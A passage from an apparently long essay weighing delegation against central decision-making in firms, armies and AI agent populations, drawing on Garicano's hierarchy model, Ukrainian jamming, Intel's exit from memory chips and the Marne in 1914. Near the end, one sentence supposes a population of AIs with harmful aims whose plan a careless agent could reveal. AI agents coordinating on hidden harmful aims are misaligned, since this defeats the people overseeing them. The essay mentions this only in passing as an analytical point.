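In this model, information technology and communication technology have opposite effects on where decisions are made. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, for instance because a database makes the answers easy to look up, workers learn more and ask less, so they make more decisions themselves and the firm needs fewer layers. When communication takes less time, $h$ falls and asking becomes more attractive than learning. If $h$ drops from 0.2 to 0.1, a manager with 50 workers can handle twice as many questions. The firm can then hire workers who know less and refer 20 percent of their problems to the manager instead of 10 percent, so managers make more of the decisions.

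In a 2014 study summarized by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in about 1,000 firms. Firms with network technology, which makes communication easier, gave plant managers less autonomy relative to the center and workers less autonomy relative to plant managers. Firms with software that makes information easier to get, such as computer-aided design, decentralized more. Bloom and colleagues did not claim to have shown cause and effect, but a general tendency for modern firms to delegate more, or for better-managed firms to buy more technology, would not easily explain two opposite results. Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar found a related change at a Colombian bank, where managers spent more of their time on the hardest loan decisions after the bank introduced computerized credit scoring.

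Garicano's original model ignores delay, so a problem solved three levels up is worth as much as one solved on the spot. Chen and Suen (2015), in *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages*, added a loss for every level a problem is passed up. If each step loses 5 percent of the output, a problem solved two levels up is worth 10 percent less than one a worker solves herself. As the loss from delay grows, the best firm has fewer layers and people who know more at every level, especially at the bottom, where solving a problem avoids the delay entirely. Managers can also supervise more subordinates, because better-trained subordinates ask for help less often. Moltke had reached much the same conclusion about officers who had to rely on slow messengers.

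Chen and Suen looked for this pattern in about 55,000 yearly records from Colombian factories between 1981 and 1991. They used exporting as a sign of costly delay because foreign demand can change while goods are in transit. Exporters had only 0.02 fewer layers, against an average of about 2.5, after allowing for size, productivity and fixed differences between firms. When Chen and Suen used the share of other exporters in the same region and industry to isolate the effect of exporting, the estimate grew to 0.2 layers, and the estimated number of subordinates per manager rose by 5.1, against an average of 5.7. The size of either effect is hard to trust when the estimates are so far apart. The directions fit the theory, but exporting is an indirect measure of urgency and differs from selling at home in many other ways.

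### Evidence on how firms are built and how they perform

The largest test of the basic model comes from France. Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Rossi-Hansberg used records of manufacturing firms and their employees from 2002 to 2007, with 553,125 yearly observations. They sorted jobs into as many as four layers and treated hourly wages as a measure of knowledge. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report these averages:

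| Layers in the firm | Hourly wage from bottom to top, in 2005 euros |
|---|---|
| One | 27.17 |
| Two | 18.15, 30.89 |
| Three | 16.91, 25.81, 57.43 |
| Four | 16.90, 24.79, 43.60, 87.66 |

Firms with more layers pay less at the bottom and far more at the top. These firms might be different kinds of business, so Caliendo and colleagues also followed the same firms over time. Average wages in a firm's existing layers fell when it added a layer and rose when it grew without adding one. Both results fit the model, in which a new layer of experts lets everyone below work with less knowledge, while a firm that grows without one has to teach its people more so that its managers aren't overloaded. Joacim Tåg later found many of the same patterns in Swedish firms.

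This is good evidence that firms economize on expertise. But wages are a rough measure of knowledge, and the French records don't show who made which decisions or whether those decisions were good.

In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom, Lucking and colleagues (2021) measured how much authority headquarters had given plant managers before the recession that began in 2007. They used one sample of firms in ten rich countries and another of American factories. In the industries that the recession hit hardest, firms that had delegated more did better than centralized ones. The researchers argue that local knowledge becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly. Ludendorff, by contrast, centralized under pressure. The firms were not randomly assigned to delegate, though, so those that did may have had other strengths. Aghion and colleagues also expected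 decentralization to be the wrong choice in many other settings.

### What Garicano's model takes for granted

A worker in Garicano's model doesn't know who can solve a hard problem, so she asks her immediate superior, who passes it up the hierarchy if necessary. But she always knows when she can't solve it herself, whereas a real clerk may mistake an unusual case for an ordinary one and never mention it. Problems in the model are also either solved or left unsolved, so a confident wrong answer loses at most one worker's output for one period and can't cause wider damage like the traffic jam in the Ardennes.

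Workers in the model also want their problems solved, so they don't hide embarrassing ones or exaggerate the difficulty of tedious ones. William Fuchs, Garicano and Luis Rayo relaxed this assumption in a 2014 paper, letting workers misstate how hard a problem is and experts overstate what they know. They found that buying advice question by question then works badly, and that the best arrangement resembles a law firm, where the experts own the output and pay the producers partly by results. That arrangement requires measurable output, and the results of strategic decisions may take years to appear.

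The model is too pessimistic because it assumes that the same problem never comes up twice, so workers learn nothing they can reuse from a manager's answer. In a real firm, the answer can become a rule, and the next worker who meets that case no longer has to ask.

A less obvious limit of Garicano's model is that it values every problem equally, so managers receive the rare problems rather than the important ones. Chandler and Williamson instead reserved capital and product policy for head office. The economist Sherwin Rosen gave an argument for their approach in 1982: a manager's good decision raises the output of everyone below, and even a good soldier is useless in the wrong war. A firm that follows both arguments has to send both hard decisions and large ones up to managers. Garicano's worker refers the hard ones because she gets stuck on them, but she may settle a large one herself without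 ever getting stuck.

Missed exceptions can even make a hierarchy look more efficient, because someone who looked only at the manager's workload would conclude that the workers had become more capable. Suppose that 10 percent of problems need the manager, but workers fail to notice a third of them. The manager then receives questions on fewer than 7 percent of problems, and at $h = 0.2$ she can serve 75 workers instead of 50.

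## The case for deciding more at the center

Moltke's reasons for delegating depended heavily on the communications of 1866. Once he had sent his note to the Crown Prince, he could not watch what the Crown Prince did with it. A general today can talk to a company commander within seconds and watch the company on a screen. Supporters of central control conclude that organizations delegated only because messages were slow and chiefs had too little attention, and that they should delegate less as both problems ease. Garicano's model supports part of this argument, because in it decisions move upward as communication gets easier.

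The center also sees the whole organization. A subordinate who acts sensibly on what he can see may still wreck a neighbor's plans, and neither may find out until it is too late.

### When one unit's initiative disrupts another

Israel tried something close to pure delegation in 1956. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe 2020), a National Defense University article, explains that the Israeli army had adopted German methods and taken them further than the Germans did. In the Suez campaign its brigades fought almost independently, with little more than a mission and a statement of intent. Israel won, but some brigades did badly, and the brigades didn't support one another and often fired on their own side. Israeli commanders decided they had given the brigades too much freedom. In the Six-Day War of 1967, division commanders made sure brigades supported each other, corps-level commanders coordinated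 the divisions, and the results were far better.

The improvement had other causes too. The Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's planes on the first morning of the 1967 war, which would have helped an army under any system of command. The new system also still allowed a lot of improvisation. Israel Tal's division barely followed its plan as it fought along the Mediterranean coast, though Ariel Sharon's made a tightly controlled attack on the fortifications at Umm-Qatef.

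Even the German crossing of the Meuse in May 1940, a favorite example of initiative, depended on central coordination. General Heinz Guderian's corps had rehearsed it before the campaign, and the 1st Panzer Division's order included a schedule for artillery fire. Once across, the division's commander pushed on through the night without orders. By morning he was holding a narrow strip of ground with about a brigade of infantry and no tanks, and the French were about to counterattack. Guderian hurried back to the river to get tanks across, and the tanks reached the ridge that decided the fight just before the French did. Lythgoe thinks admirers of German initiative forget that the advance had to be rescued.

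He argues more generally that the commander's intent, like a detailed plan, depends on a forecast of the battle. As events depart from the forecast, units that rely on the intent gradually stop acting together unless somebody updates their understanding. This suggests that intent works best over short periods. Moltke's note to the Crown Prince, for example, had to remain valid for less than a day.

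Anthony King, a professor of war studies, argues in Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider* that the older doctrine suited smaller actions, in which an officer who changed the direction of an assault affected mainly his own troops. Now even junior commanders have to combine ground, air and naval forces, and often have to consider civilians and public information too. A lieutenant who calls in an air strike on the wrong house may lose the government an ally without changing anything on the battlefield, so governments have a reason to keep control of some very small decisions.

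King also points out that the Allies of the Second World War massed their artillery at army level. This made their divisions slower. In July 1944 a Canadian division south of Caen stopped to wait for air and artillery support when the way ahead was open. But the Allies did better than the Germans in campaigns that depended on concentrating very large forces. King wants to keep initiative but have commanders rehearse it together and coordinate it with their neighbors' actions.

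### Jamming in Ukraine

Radio jamming in Ukraine is a clear case of one unit's sensible decision harming another unit. A jammer protects troops by drowning out the signals that control enemy drones, but it drowns out friendly signals too. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, written for the Australian Army after three years of periodic visits to Ukrainian forces, describes an operation at Pokrovsk in January 2025. A battalion's drone teams had two hours to strike a list of targets, and the battalion had adjusted its own jamming so that they could launch. The neighboring units had not adjusted theirs, it was hard to tell which of them was still jamming, and the operation took eight hours.

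*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that the best Ukrainian assault units deal with this by planning carefully. They divide an attack into about seven phases over five to ten days and change the mix of weapons as they go. During the assault they jam heavily, which interferes with their own drones, so they rely on unguided artillery. Two commanders who developed the method put losses in successful attacks at about 5 percent in good terrain and 10 percent in bad, compared with up to 50 percent in failed attacks without it. This comparison overstates the method's benefit because it sets successes against failures, and it rests on the experience of only two people.

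All this supports coordination, but coordination doesn't have to go through a superior. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations* reports that when higher headquarters try to manage everyone's jamming, they get more requests than they can handle and the units below are left waiting. Companies that coordinate jamming directly with their neighbors interfere with each other far less and need less radio traffic. They can do this partly because they can log in to one another's drone video. One Ukrainian company command post, with a staff of six, had about as much information as a much larger Western one.

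The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, defend central decision-making by counting communication links. If each of $n$ units must deal with every other, there are $n(n-1)$ links, counting each direction separately, whereas a central hub needs only $n$. For twenty units, that is 380 links against 20. But twenty companies along a front mainly need to deal with their immediate neighbors, which makes only 19 pairs. A hub is much more useful when every unit's choice affects all the others, as when several divisions share a few roads or an army has too few guns for all its units.

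### What a second approval does

Central control also changes which mistakes an organization makes. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two ways of using a pair of equally fallible reviewers. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a "polyarchy", either can approve it, so a project that one rejects gets a second chance with the other.

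If each reviewer passes a project with probability $p$, the hierarchy passes it with probability $p^2$ and the polyarchy with probability $p(2-p)$. Suppose a reviewer passes 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. The last three columns below show the total gain from 50 good projects and 50 bad ones, under different assumptions about what each good project earns and each bad one loses.

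| Rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Earns 1, loses 1 | Earns 1, loses 3 | Earns 3, loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% | 30 | 10 | 110 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% | 30 | 26 | 94 |
| Either may approve | 96% | 36% | 30 | −6 | 126 |

When a bad project loses as much as a good one earns, all three rules do equally well. If a bad project loses three times what a good one earns, requiring two approvals is by far the best rule, and letting either reviewer approve loses money. If a good project earns three times what a bad one loses, the second approval mostly blocks good projects. More generally, a second approval is worth having when bad projects are common or expensive. In the military examples, a general might reasonably want a second approval before a column leaves its assigned road, but not before a patrol seizes an undefended bridge.

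Sah and Stiglitz add that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one unit's decision affects how well other units' projects turn out, as with jamming. However, their model doesn't give the center better judgment, since the second reviewer knows no more than the first and is just as likely to be wrong. They had also concluded in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984) that the conditions favoring polyarchy seem more plausible than those favoring hierarchy.

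An organization can make fewer mistakes of both kinds by paying for more reviews. If two pairs of reviewers look at each project, and it goes ahead when both members of either pair approve, 87 percent of good projects and 8 percent of bad ones pass. Replacing each of the four reviewers with a group of four organized the same way changes these figures to 94 percent and about 1 percent, but a project may then need up to sixteen reviews. Sah and Stiglitz showed that fallible reviewers can screen projects perfectly with enough layers, and that only the cost of the reviews prevents this.

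An AI developer could get reliable decisions by using many error-prone reviews that each take little inference compute, but each review would use compute that could have run another worker. The calculation also assumes that reviewers err independently. If the second reviewer always makes the same mistakes as the first, a second approval only adds delay.

### Commanders who can see everything

Sah and Stiglitz called it misleading to argue that more power at the center can do no harm because a superior can choose not to intervene. A superior with the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when something goes wrong, and must therefore keep collecting the information that would reveal it. Subordinates don't really have the decision unless the superior firmly commits not to intervene.

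StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016) describes how, by the 1960s, the White House could telephone an American infantry battalion commander in the Vietnamese jungle. The same officer might have his brigade, division and corps commanders circling overhead in helicopters, all offering advice or giving orders. The historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War*, used Vietnam to argue that more reporting can overload a headquarters instead of informing it. Lythgoe, who cites him, thinks that attempts to use technology to give senior commanders a better picture have mostly failed. They also create a demand for information that lower commanders have to keep meeting.

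Van Creveld also criticized British command on the Somme in 1916. On 1 July, when the British army had more than 57,000 casualties, the infantry attacked behind artillery fire that moved forward on a fixed timetable. Telephone lines seldom survived beyond the British trenches, so headquarters had little idea where the attack was succeeding and couldn't adjust the timetable to help the troops who had got through.

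A supporter of central control can fairly reply that the Somme shows the danger of directing a battle without good communications, which armies now have. *The British Army, Information Management and the First World War Revolution* found that the British also got better at handling information by 1918, though not in every respect. Vietnam is harder to explain this way, because communications there were excellent and senior commanders could see the fighting for themselves.

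Live drone video has brought the problem back in Ukraine. According to *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the country's top commander, quite often contacts battalion and company commanders directly in sectors he considers important and tells them what to do. Other senior officers do the same. They usually have more experience of tactics than of high command, and they want to prevent casualties they can see coming. But subordinates begin to wait for instructions. The officers in between lose track of what the top commander wants and have trouble taking charge again when his attention moves elsewhere. Headquarters also neglects its own larger decisions.

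Ukraine's forces inherited a Soviet tradition of command, so video isn't the only cause. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* finds that drones have also moved authority down to lower tactical levels, where officers may now have more information than they can handle.

Even a perfect view from above leaves out a lot. In Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, the Russia specialist Roger McDermott points out that a general can't learn from an icon on a map whether a company commander has slept in the past two days, or whether the soldiers trust their replacements. The article is commentary, not a field study, but cameras are bad at collecting this kind of information.

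Sometimes, though, headquarters knows something the unit cannot. Suppose a company breaks through the enemy line and keeps going, while enemy artillery knocks out some of the jammers protecting it. The company can't tell where its protection now ends, but a higher headquarters with a survey of the radio spectrum can, and a warning would save lives. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations* advises senior commanders to give this kind of help, using the forces under their own control to protect subordinates and make up for their errors, without trying to correct everything that looks untidy on the screen.

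The Russian army uses video for much closer control. Watling describes command posts that track groups of two to five soldiers by drone and guide them by radio toward Ukrainian positions. This lets Russia use badly trained infantry for a difficult task, with attention from the command post partly replacing the years of preparation that Prussia gave its officers. The tactics inflict growing casualties, but Watling judges them inefficient because Russia does little to support its infantry and so wastes many of the openings it creates.

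### AI as the center

All these headquarters were short of human attention, even where they had plenty of information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could ease this shortage. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that nobody can plan an economy from the center, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. They think AI weakens this argument by turning more local knowledge into data that can be sent to the center, and by letting the center process much more of it.

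Their model has a headquarters and $N$ local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. If a manager's knowledge can't leave her head, she should control the café, because that gives her the best reason to keep learning about her customers. If the knowledge can move, the choice depends on how much the cafés gain from coordination. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's efforts, and $\alpha$ the share of that return, before the multiplication, that she could get on her own. Headquarters can process only $K$ of the cafés. If the managers are all alike, central control is certain to be better when

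$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Whether the condition holds depends heavily on the center's capacity. With 100 cafés and $\alpha = 0.5$, if headquarters can process ten of them, coordination must multiply the return about fifteenfold, which is hardly plausible. If it can process all 100, a factor of just over 1.5 is enough. Central control can still be better when the condition fails.

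Some retailers centralized store decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies gave each store instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a store manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Both companies planned work centrally, as Taylor's planning department had, but with much better data.

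Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growing size of firms. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent now. This is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show who makes the decisions inside those firms. General Motors was very large, but its divisions ran their own daily business.

They accept that some decisions would stay local even if AIs made all of them, because messages take time and nobody can write instructions for every contingency. They also think local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, which agrees with what Aghion and colleagues found in the recession. So a firm might centralize its ordinary business and still need capable people or AIs on the spot when something unusual happens.

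In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the argument much further. He imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai can't supervise 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could review every change to the company's code and answer every customer's message. A central AI would learn from what all the copies saw, so the company would work from one coherent vision. Only the number of chips would limit its oversight. Patel also claims that copies would have no agency problem, the loss that arises when subordinates have aims of their own, though that is open to testing.

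Patel suggests Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central AI, because one strategic insight might be worth billions and one missed risk might cost tens of billions. He describes the essay as casual speculation and says he is 25 percent sure it is roughly right. He also thinks the center would still need outside correction, because a firm's internal plans can drift from reality as it grows, and profits and losses in the market would have to show when that had happened.

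A limit set only by chips is still severe for an AI population that is short of compute. But planning a few strategic decisions takes much less compute than supervising every agent. Suppose the developer with 300,000 agents gives a tenth of its compute to a central planner that thinks at length about those decisions. The developer can still run 270,000 agents. If the center instead uses a model the same size as the agents to read everything they write, the reading takes about as many operations as the writing, and the number of agents falls to about 150,000. Reasoning about what it reads would reduce the number further.

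Patel compares the central AI and its copies to speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. This saves time but not computation, because the larger model still has to process every word. A center that read summaries a tenth as long would leave room for about 273,000 agents, but it would have only the information the agents put in their summaries.

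## The case that strategy is made in execution

Supporters of delegation and of central control disagree about who should make which decisions, but both assume that someone can tell in advance which decisions are strategic. The third view rejects this assumption because senior managers may recognize a strategy only after routine choices have produced it.

### Deliberate and emergent strategy

The management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters treated strategy as a pattern in what an organization does, whether or not anybody planned it. A strategy is deliberate to the extent that the organization carries out what its leaders intended, and emergent to the extent that the pattern forms without such an intention or despite one. For example, a small publisher might bring out a cookbook because one editor likes it. If it sells and other editors propose similar books, cookbooks could make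 up most of the list six years later, an emergent strategy that nobody planned.

A strategy is fully deliberate only if leaders work out their intentions in detail, everyone in the organization shares them, and no outside force interferes. These conditions are seldom all met, so Christensen and Donovan (2008) think few intended strategies survive without significant changes. They add that managers usually regard the choices behind an emergent strategy as tactical. For example, Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, put his second store in another small town near the first. Intel accepted an order from Busicom, a second-tier Japanese calculator company, and the work led it to the microprocessor.

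Mintzberg and Waters (1985) placed eight kinds of strategy on a continuum from deliberate to emergent. In a "planned" strategy, near the deliberate end, leaders set precise aims and use formal controls to reach them. In an "umbrella" strategy, they set boundaries and let others act freely within them, which is close to mission command. In a "process" strategy, they control hiring, the organization's structure and how decisions are made, but leave the content of the decisions to others. A "consensus" strategy, near the emergent end, forms when people settle into a common pattern by adjusting to one another.

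This vocabulary could make the third view true by definition, because if every pattern counts as a strategy, so does any habit. The more substantial claim is that many small choices, each easy to reverse, can add up to a commitment that is hard to reverse. The publisher can cancel any one cookbook, but by the sixth year it may have lost its novelists and the editors who knew them. The pattern can also be a bad one, as when NASA gradually came to accept damage to the rocket seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

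### How Intel left the memory business

Robert Burgelman of Stanford did the best-known study of such a process, at Intel. The company introduced the DRAM, a chip that holds the data a computer is working on, in 1970 and became the first successful maker of semiconductor memory. Japanese competitors then took most of the market. According to Stanford GSB (1996), many of Intel's top managers still thought of it as a DRAM company when its share of that market had fallen to 2 or 3 percent.

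Intel made memory chips and microprocessors in the same plants, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The plants could process only so many wafers, so middle managers from production planning and finance met regularly to divide the capacity among products. Their rule was to maximize the margin on each wafer.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a wafer of memory chips earns $300 over its direct costs, a wafer of microprocessors earns $1,200, and Intel's plants can start 1,000 wafers a month. The planners give microprocessors as many wafers as customers will pay for, and memory gets the rest. If customers want 300 wafers of microprocessors a month in the first year, 600 in the second and 900 in the third, memory's allotment falls from 700 wafers to 400 to 100. At each meeting the planners only have to compare two margins and check the orders, so none of them has to ask whether Intel should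 be in the memory business.

Burgelman concluded that in 1983 and 1984 these managers had in effect chosen to leave the DRAM market. Andrew Grove, then Intel's chief operating officer, later recalled that only one plant in eight was still producing memories when top management decided to get out. Yet Intel still spent as much on research for DRAMs as for microprocessors, and its memory engineers led the company in manufacturing technology. Its managers still thought of Intel as a memory company, although its factories mostly made microprocessors.

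Intel's top managers made the decision to get out of memories in the middle of 1985. As FAB's *From memory to microprocessors* retells it, Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memories. Grove then asked why they shouldn't do it themselves.

This decision was more than a formality, because the planners could take factory space away from memory chips but couldn't end the research, close plants or tell customers to buy elsewhere. Intel lost $173 million in 1986, though Rumelt points out in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that it had a profitable and growing microprocessor business to fall back on. The planners' earlier choices had made it much easier for top management to leave a business that had defined the company.

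*Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a simulation study based on the theory Burgelman drew from Intel, collects several of his reservations about how far the case generalizes. Intel's planners could move production bit by bit only because its plants could at first be converted fairly easily from memory to other chips. Burgelman allowed that the company might have been lucky. He also thought that a quicker exit from memory might have gone worse, because the delay kept Intel from changing too fast. According to the simulation study, a company that moves money to a new business too early weakens the old one, which is still paying for both, while a company that moves too late has to wait longer for the new business to support itself.

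A single small choice can also become strategic. In late 1994 users found a small flaw in Intel's Pentium microprocessor. Intel considered such flaws routine in a new chip and was reluctant to replace the chips it had sold. But because of its "Intel Inside" advertising, the public had come to think of Intel as a consumer brand, and its reluctance caused an uproar. Within weeks Intel promised to exchange every flawed chip. Stanford GSB reports Burgelman and Grove's view that the company had not realized how much its advertising had changed its business.

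### The strategic corporal

The military version of this argument concerns single acts. In *The Strategic Corporal*, Krulak (1999), then commandant of the U.S. Marine Corps, describes a fictional squad leader, Corporal Hernandez, whose platoon is guarding a relief operation in an African city. Krulak expected Marines to fight a "three block war", in which they might hand out food, keep hostile groups apart and fight a battle on the same day within three city blocks. A corporal in that position has to choose quickly, with no senior officer nearby, and the choice may affect the whole campaign. According to Small Wars Journal, this was partly because cheap video equipment and the internet could spread the actions of a few Marines around the world.

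In late 2003 a small group of American military police reservists, mostly junior in rank, abused Iraqi detainees at Abu Ghraib prison and photographed the abuse. Charles Graner, whom prosecutors described as the ringleader, was a specialist, the same pay grade as a corporal. Another specialist, Joseph Darby, gave the photographs to Army investigators in January 2004, and CBS broadcast some of them that April. Two years later President George W. Bush called Abu Ghraib the biggest mistake of the American involvement in Iraq so far, and said the country had been suffering the consequences for a long time.

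The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded in 2008 that the abuse was not simply the work of a few soldiers acting on their own, and pointed to harsh interrogation methods that senior officials had approved. This makes the case a weaker example of a corporal changing a war alone, but it fits the broader claim that strategy is made in execution quite well. Once prison guards were carrying it out, a policy made in Washington became something its authors had not described.

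Krulak wanted corporals who could make their decisions well, instead of leaving those decisions to generals. Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018) describes how the Marine Corps lengthened its basic training by ten days, added exercises in ethics and tactical decisions, and introduced the Crucible, a 54-hour test in which recruits get little food or sleep and can succeed only by relying on one another. It is doubtful that this was enough. Kennedy, a Marine lieutenant colonel, wrote in *Equipping Our Strategic Corporal for 21st Century Warfare* that the Corps recruited such corporals poorly, trained and educated them too little, and left them only marginally prepared. Modern War Institute complains that many people outside the Marines have since turned the idea into a myth of the "toxic" corporal, a warning about the harm junior people can do, and have forgotten that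 Krulak argued for developing them.

### What senior people do with their time

If organizations reserved their best judgment for strategy, chief executives' diaries should show it. In a study published in 1973, Mintzberg observed five chief executives for five days each. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. Of their 368 conversations and meetings, he counted only one as general planning not tied to a specific issue. The sample is very small, however, and some of the five led nonprofits.

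A much larger record gives a less frantic picture. Porter and Nohria, in *How CEOs Manage Time*, followed 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each. Their companies had average revenue of $13.1 billion. Each executive's assistant recorded what the executive was doing in 15-minute units, day and night, which produced nearly 60,000 hours of data. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average, and spent them mainly on these things:

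| Activity | Share of working time | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of business units and functions | 25% | 15.6 |
| Developing people and relationships | 25% | 15.6 |
| Strategy | 21% | 13.1 |
| Organizational structure and culture | 16% | 10.0 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 4% | 2.5 |

The executives spent 36 percent of their time reacting to events. They spent 28 percent of their time alone, but only 18 percent of that solitary time came in blocks of two hours or more, leaving about three hours a week for uninterrupted thought. All of them had recently taken the job and had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, so longer-serving ones may behave differently.

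Whether this counts as concentrating on strategy depends on what strategy includes. Strategy and acquisitions together took a quarter of the time, and adding structure and culture raises the figure to 41 percent. A chief who spends a month choosing the head of the largest division is also making a strategic decision, though that time would appear in the table under people. Even under a broad definition, a good deal of senior judgment goes to other matters. Porter and Nohria thought some executives, especially those who had previously run operations, spent too long on reviews they could have left to subordinates. They also thought the head of a large company can almost never spend enough time on strategy.

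The diaries suggest that chiefs don't spend most of their time thinking about a few large strategic questions, but they don't show whether people lower down decide those questions instead. A chief could spend only a fifth of the week on strategy and still make every large decision in the company.

They also can't show whether a different use of time would be better. To find out, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO behavior and firm performance*, collected data on one week's activities from 1,114 chief executives in six countries. A machine-learning program sorted the executives into two types by their behavior. "Leaders" held high-level meetings that brought several functions together, while "managers" more often met one person at a time from core functions. In a 2017 draft, the researchers also associated the "manager" type with plant visits and supplier meetings.

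Firms that hired leaders performed better, but only after about three years, which makes it less likely that successful firms simply attracted leaders. Bandiera and colleagues attribute the difference to bad matches between firms and executives, not to leaders being better in general, since some firms need a hands-on chief. An earlier version of the paper, *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, estimated that 17 percent of the executives were in the wrong kind of firm. The measure records whom executives met, so it can't show how much of their judgment went into strategy.

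### The judgment inside the rule

A defender of concentrated judgment could argue that Intel used it effectively, by concentrating on the method of allocating plant capacity instead of on each allocation. Somebody at Intel had to decide that planners would divide capacity by margin per wafer, rather than keep each product's share the same as last year or protect whichever product top management considered the heart of the company. Choosing the rule took some thought, but applying it each month took only arithmetic. Mintzberg and Waters would have called this approach a process strategy.

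Intel also had a reason to let middle managers apply the rule. *Hybrid Organizations* (2006), written in the voice of Intel's management, argues that "allocators" in a central office are "certainly not the answer", because a company that settled every conflict over resources at the top would start to resemble a communist economy. Middle managers are numerous enough to cover all of the company's work.

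Burgelman and Grove later drew on the experience to advise companies to move resources steadily toward what was thriving, and to make managers who would give up profits for "strategic reasons" prove their case. The second requirement protects the first from the people most attached to the old strategy. If senior managers can set the first aside whenever they feel strongly, it will fail in just the cases where their judgment is out of date.

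The reply is persuasive about memory chips, but a rule like Intel's can compare only products that already have margins. According to the simulation study, a new venture can seldom show its worth before it receives resources, so even a purely financial rule favors established businesses. Burgelman therefore gave an important role to spare resources outside the official system, which middle managers could use to try things the rule would have rejected. A bad rule also takes as little effort to apply as a good one. If Intel's accounts had badly understated the cost of making microprocessors, the planners would have repeated the mistake every month.

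Nobody designed the rule to take Intel out of the memory business. Its authors had a sound idea of what made a good use of a wafer, and the planners' figures then led to a conclusion that many top managers resisted. So the rule contained considered judgment, but the strategy that resulted was still emergent.

### What this implies for occasional expensive reasoning

If small choices do make strategy, an AI that decides in advance when to spend more compute on reasoning will often pick the wrong moments. It might produce an excellent plan while 300,000 agents, each reasoning sensibly but with little compute, took the population in a different direction, as Intel's planners did with their company. Reasoning carefully at one step in ten might prevent this, but it would cut the number of agents by about nine-tenths.

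If the defender's reading of Intel is right, the AI could use its compute-intensive reasoning to design rules. Suppose designing one rule takes as much compute as a million ordinary steps. If each of the 300,000 agents then applies the rule in a thousand steps, designing it adds only about a third of one percent to the compute for each of those steps. Scarce compute would hardly limit such a population, provided the rule was good and the agents applied it to the kind of cases it was designed for.

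An AI can also guard against drift by periodically reasoning at length about what its small choices have added up to, without having to predict which ones will matter. For a year or more, Intel's production figures showed that it was ceasing to be a memory company. An AI that spent the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary steps on such a review after every 10,000 steps would use only 10 percent more compute and could still run about 273,000 agents.

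But a periodic review helps only when the damage builds up slowly and the organization can still change course. Intel had years, and no single month's allocation committed it to anything. At Abu Ghraib, a later review could not undo the abuse. When one step taken with little thought can do that much harm, the agent taking it needs good judgment, or a rule must prevent the step. The same would apply to a population of AIs with harmful aims, since one agent's careless act could reveal the whole plan.

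## Whether the decisions that matter are recognized and reach the top in time

When a decision can't be undone, senior judgment helps only if somebody lower down sees that it is unusual, passes it up in time, and describes it accurately. Unlike the workers in Garicano's model, real subordinates may not notice a hard problem, and those who do may keep quiet or understate it. All of these failures happened at the Marne in September 1914 and again before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

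### The Marne, September 1914

Germany hoped to defeat France within weeks by sending its right wing, three armies, through Belgium and around the French flank. Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the outer edge of this wing, next to Karl von Bülow's Second Army. Moltke the Younger directed eight armies, seven in the west and one in the east. Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, points out that the plan required much closer coordination than the wars of 1866 and 1870, since the armies had to advance on a tight schedule as one front. He found no sign that German officers had discussed what this meant for the independence they valued so highly.

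In mid-August Moltke set up his headquarters at Koblenz, 250 kilometers from the right wing, and later moved it to Luxembourg. Signalers had to encrypt each wireless message, pass it through relay stations and decrypt it. By September this could take 24 hours, so an order based on an army's report could arrive two days after the army sent the report. To keep reports short, commanders announced successes but left out the numbers of prisoners and guns they had taken, which would have helped headquarters judge how badly they had hurt the enemy. The 1910 regulations also excused fighting units from making sure their reports got through, and higher headquarters had to send officers to collect the news.

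On 4 September Moltke learned that French troops were gathering near Paris, and ordered First and Second Armies to stop and face the city. The order surprised Kluck when it arrived the next morning. He learned the reason only that evening, from Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch of Moltke's staff. By then the French were attacking from Paris. Kluck turned west to meet them while Bülow fought other French forces to the south, and the two armies drew apart. On 7 September Kluck heard that the British were advancing into the gap, but not that Bülow had widened the gap by pulling back his right wing. On 8 September the gap was 50 kilometers across and only weak forces covered it. Moltke had heard nothing from either army for two days.

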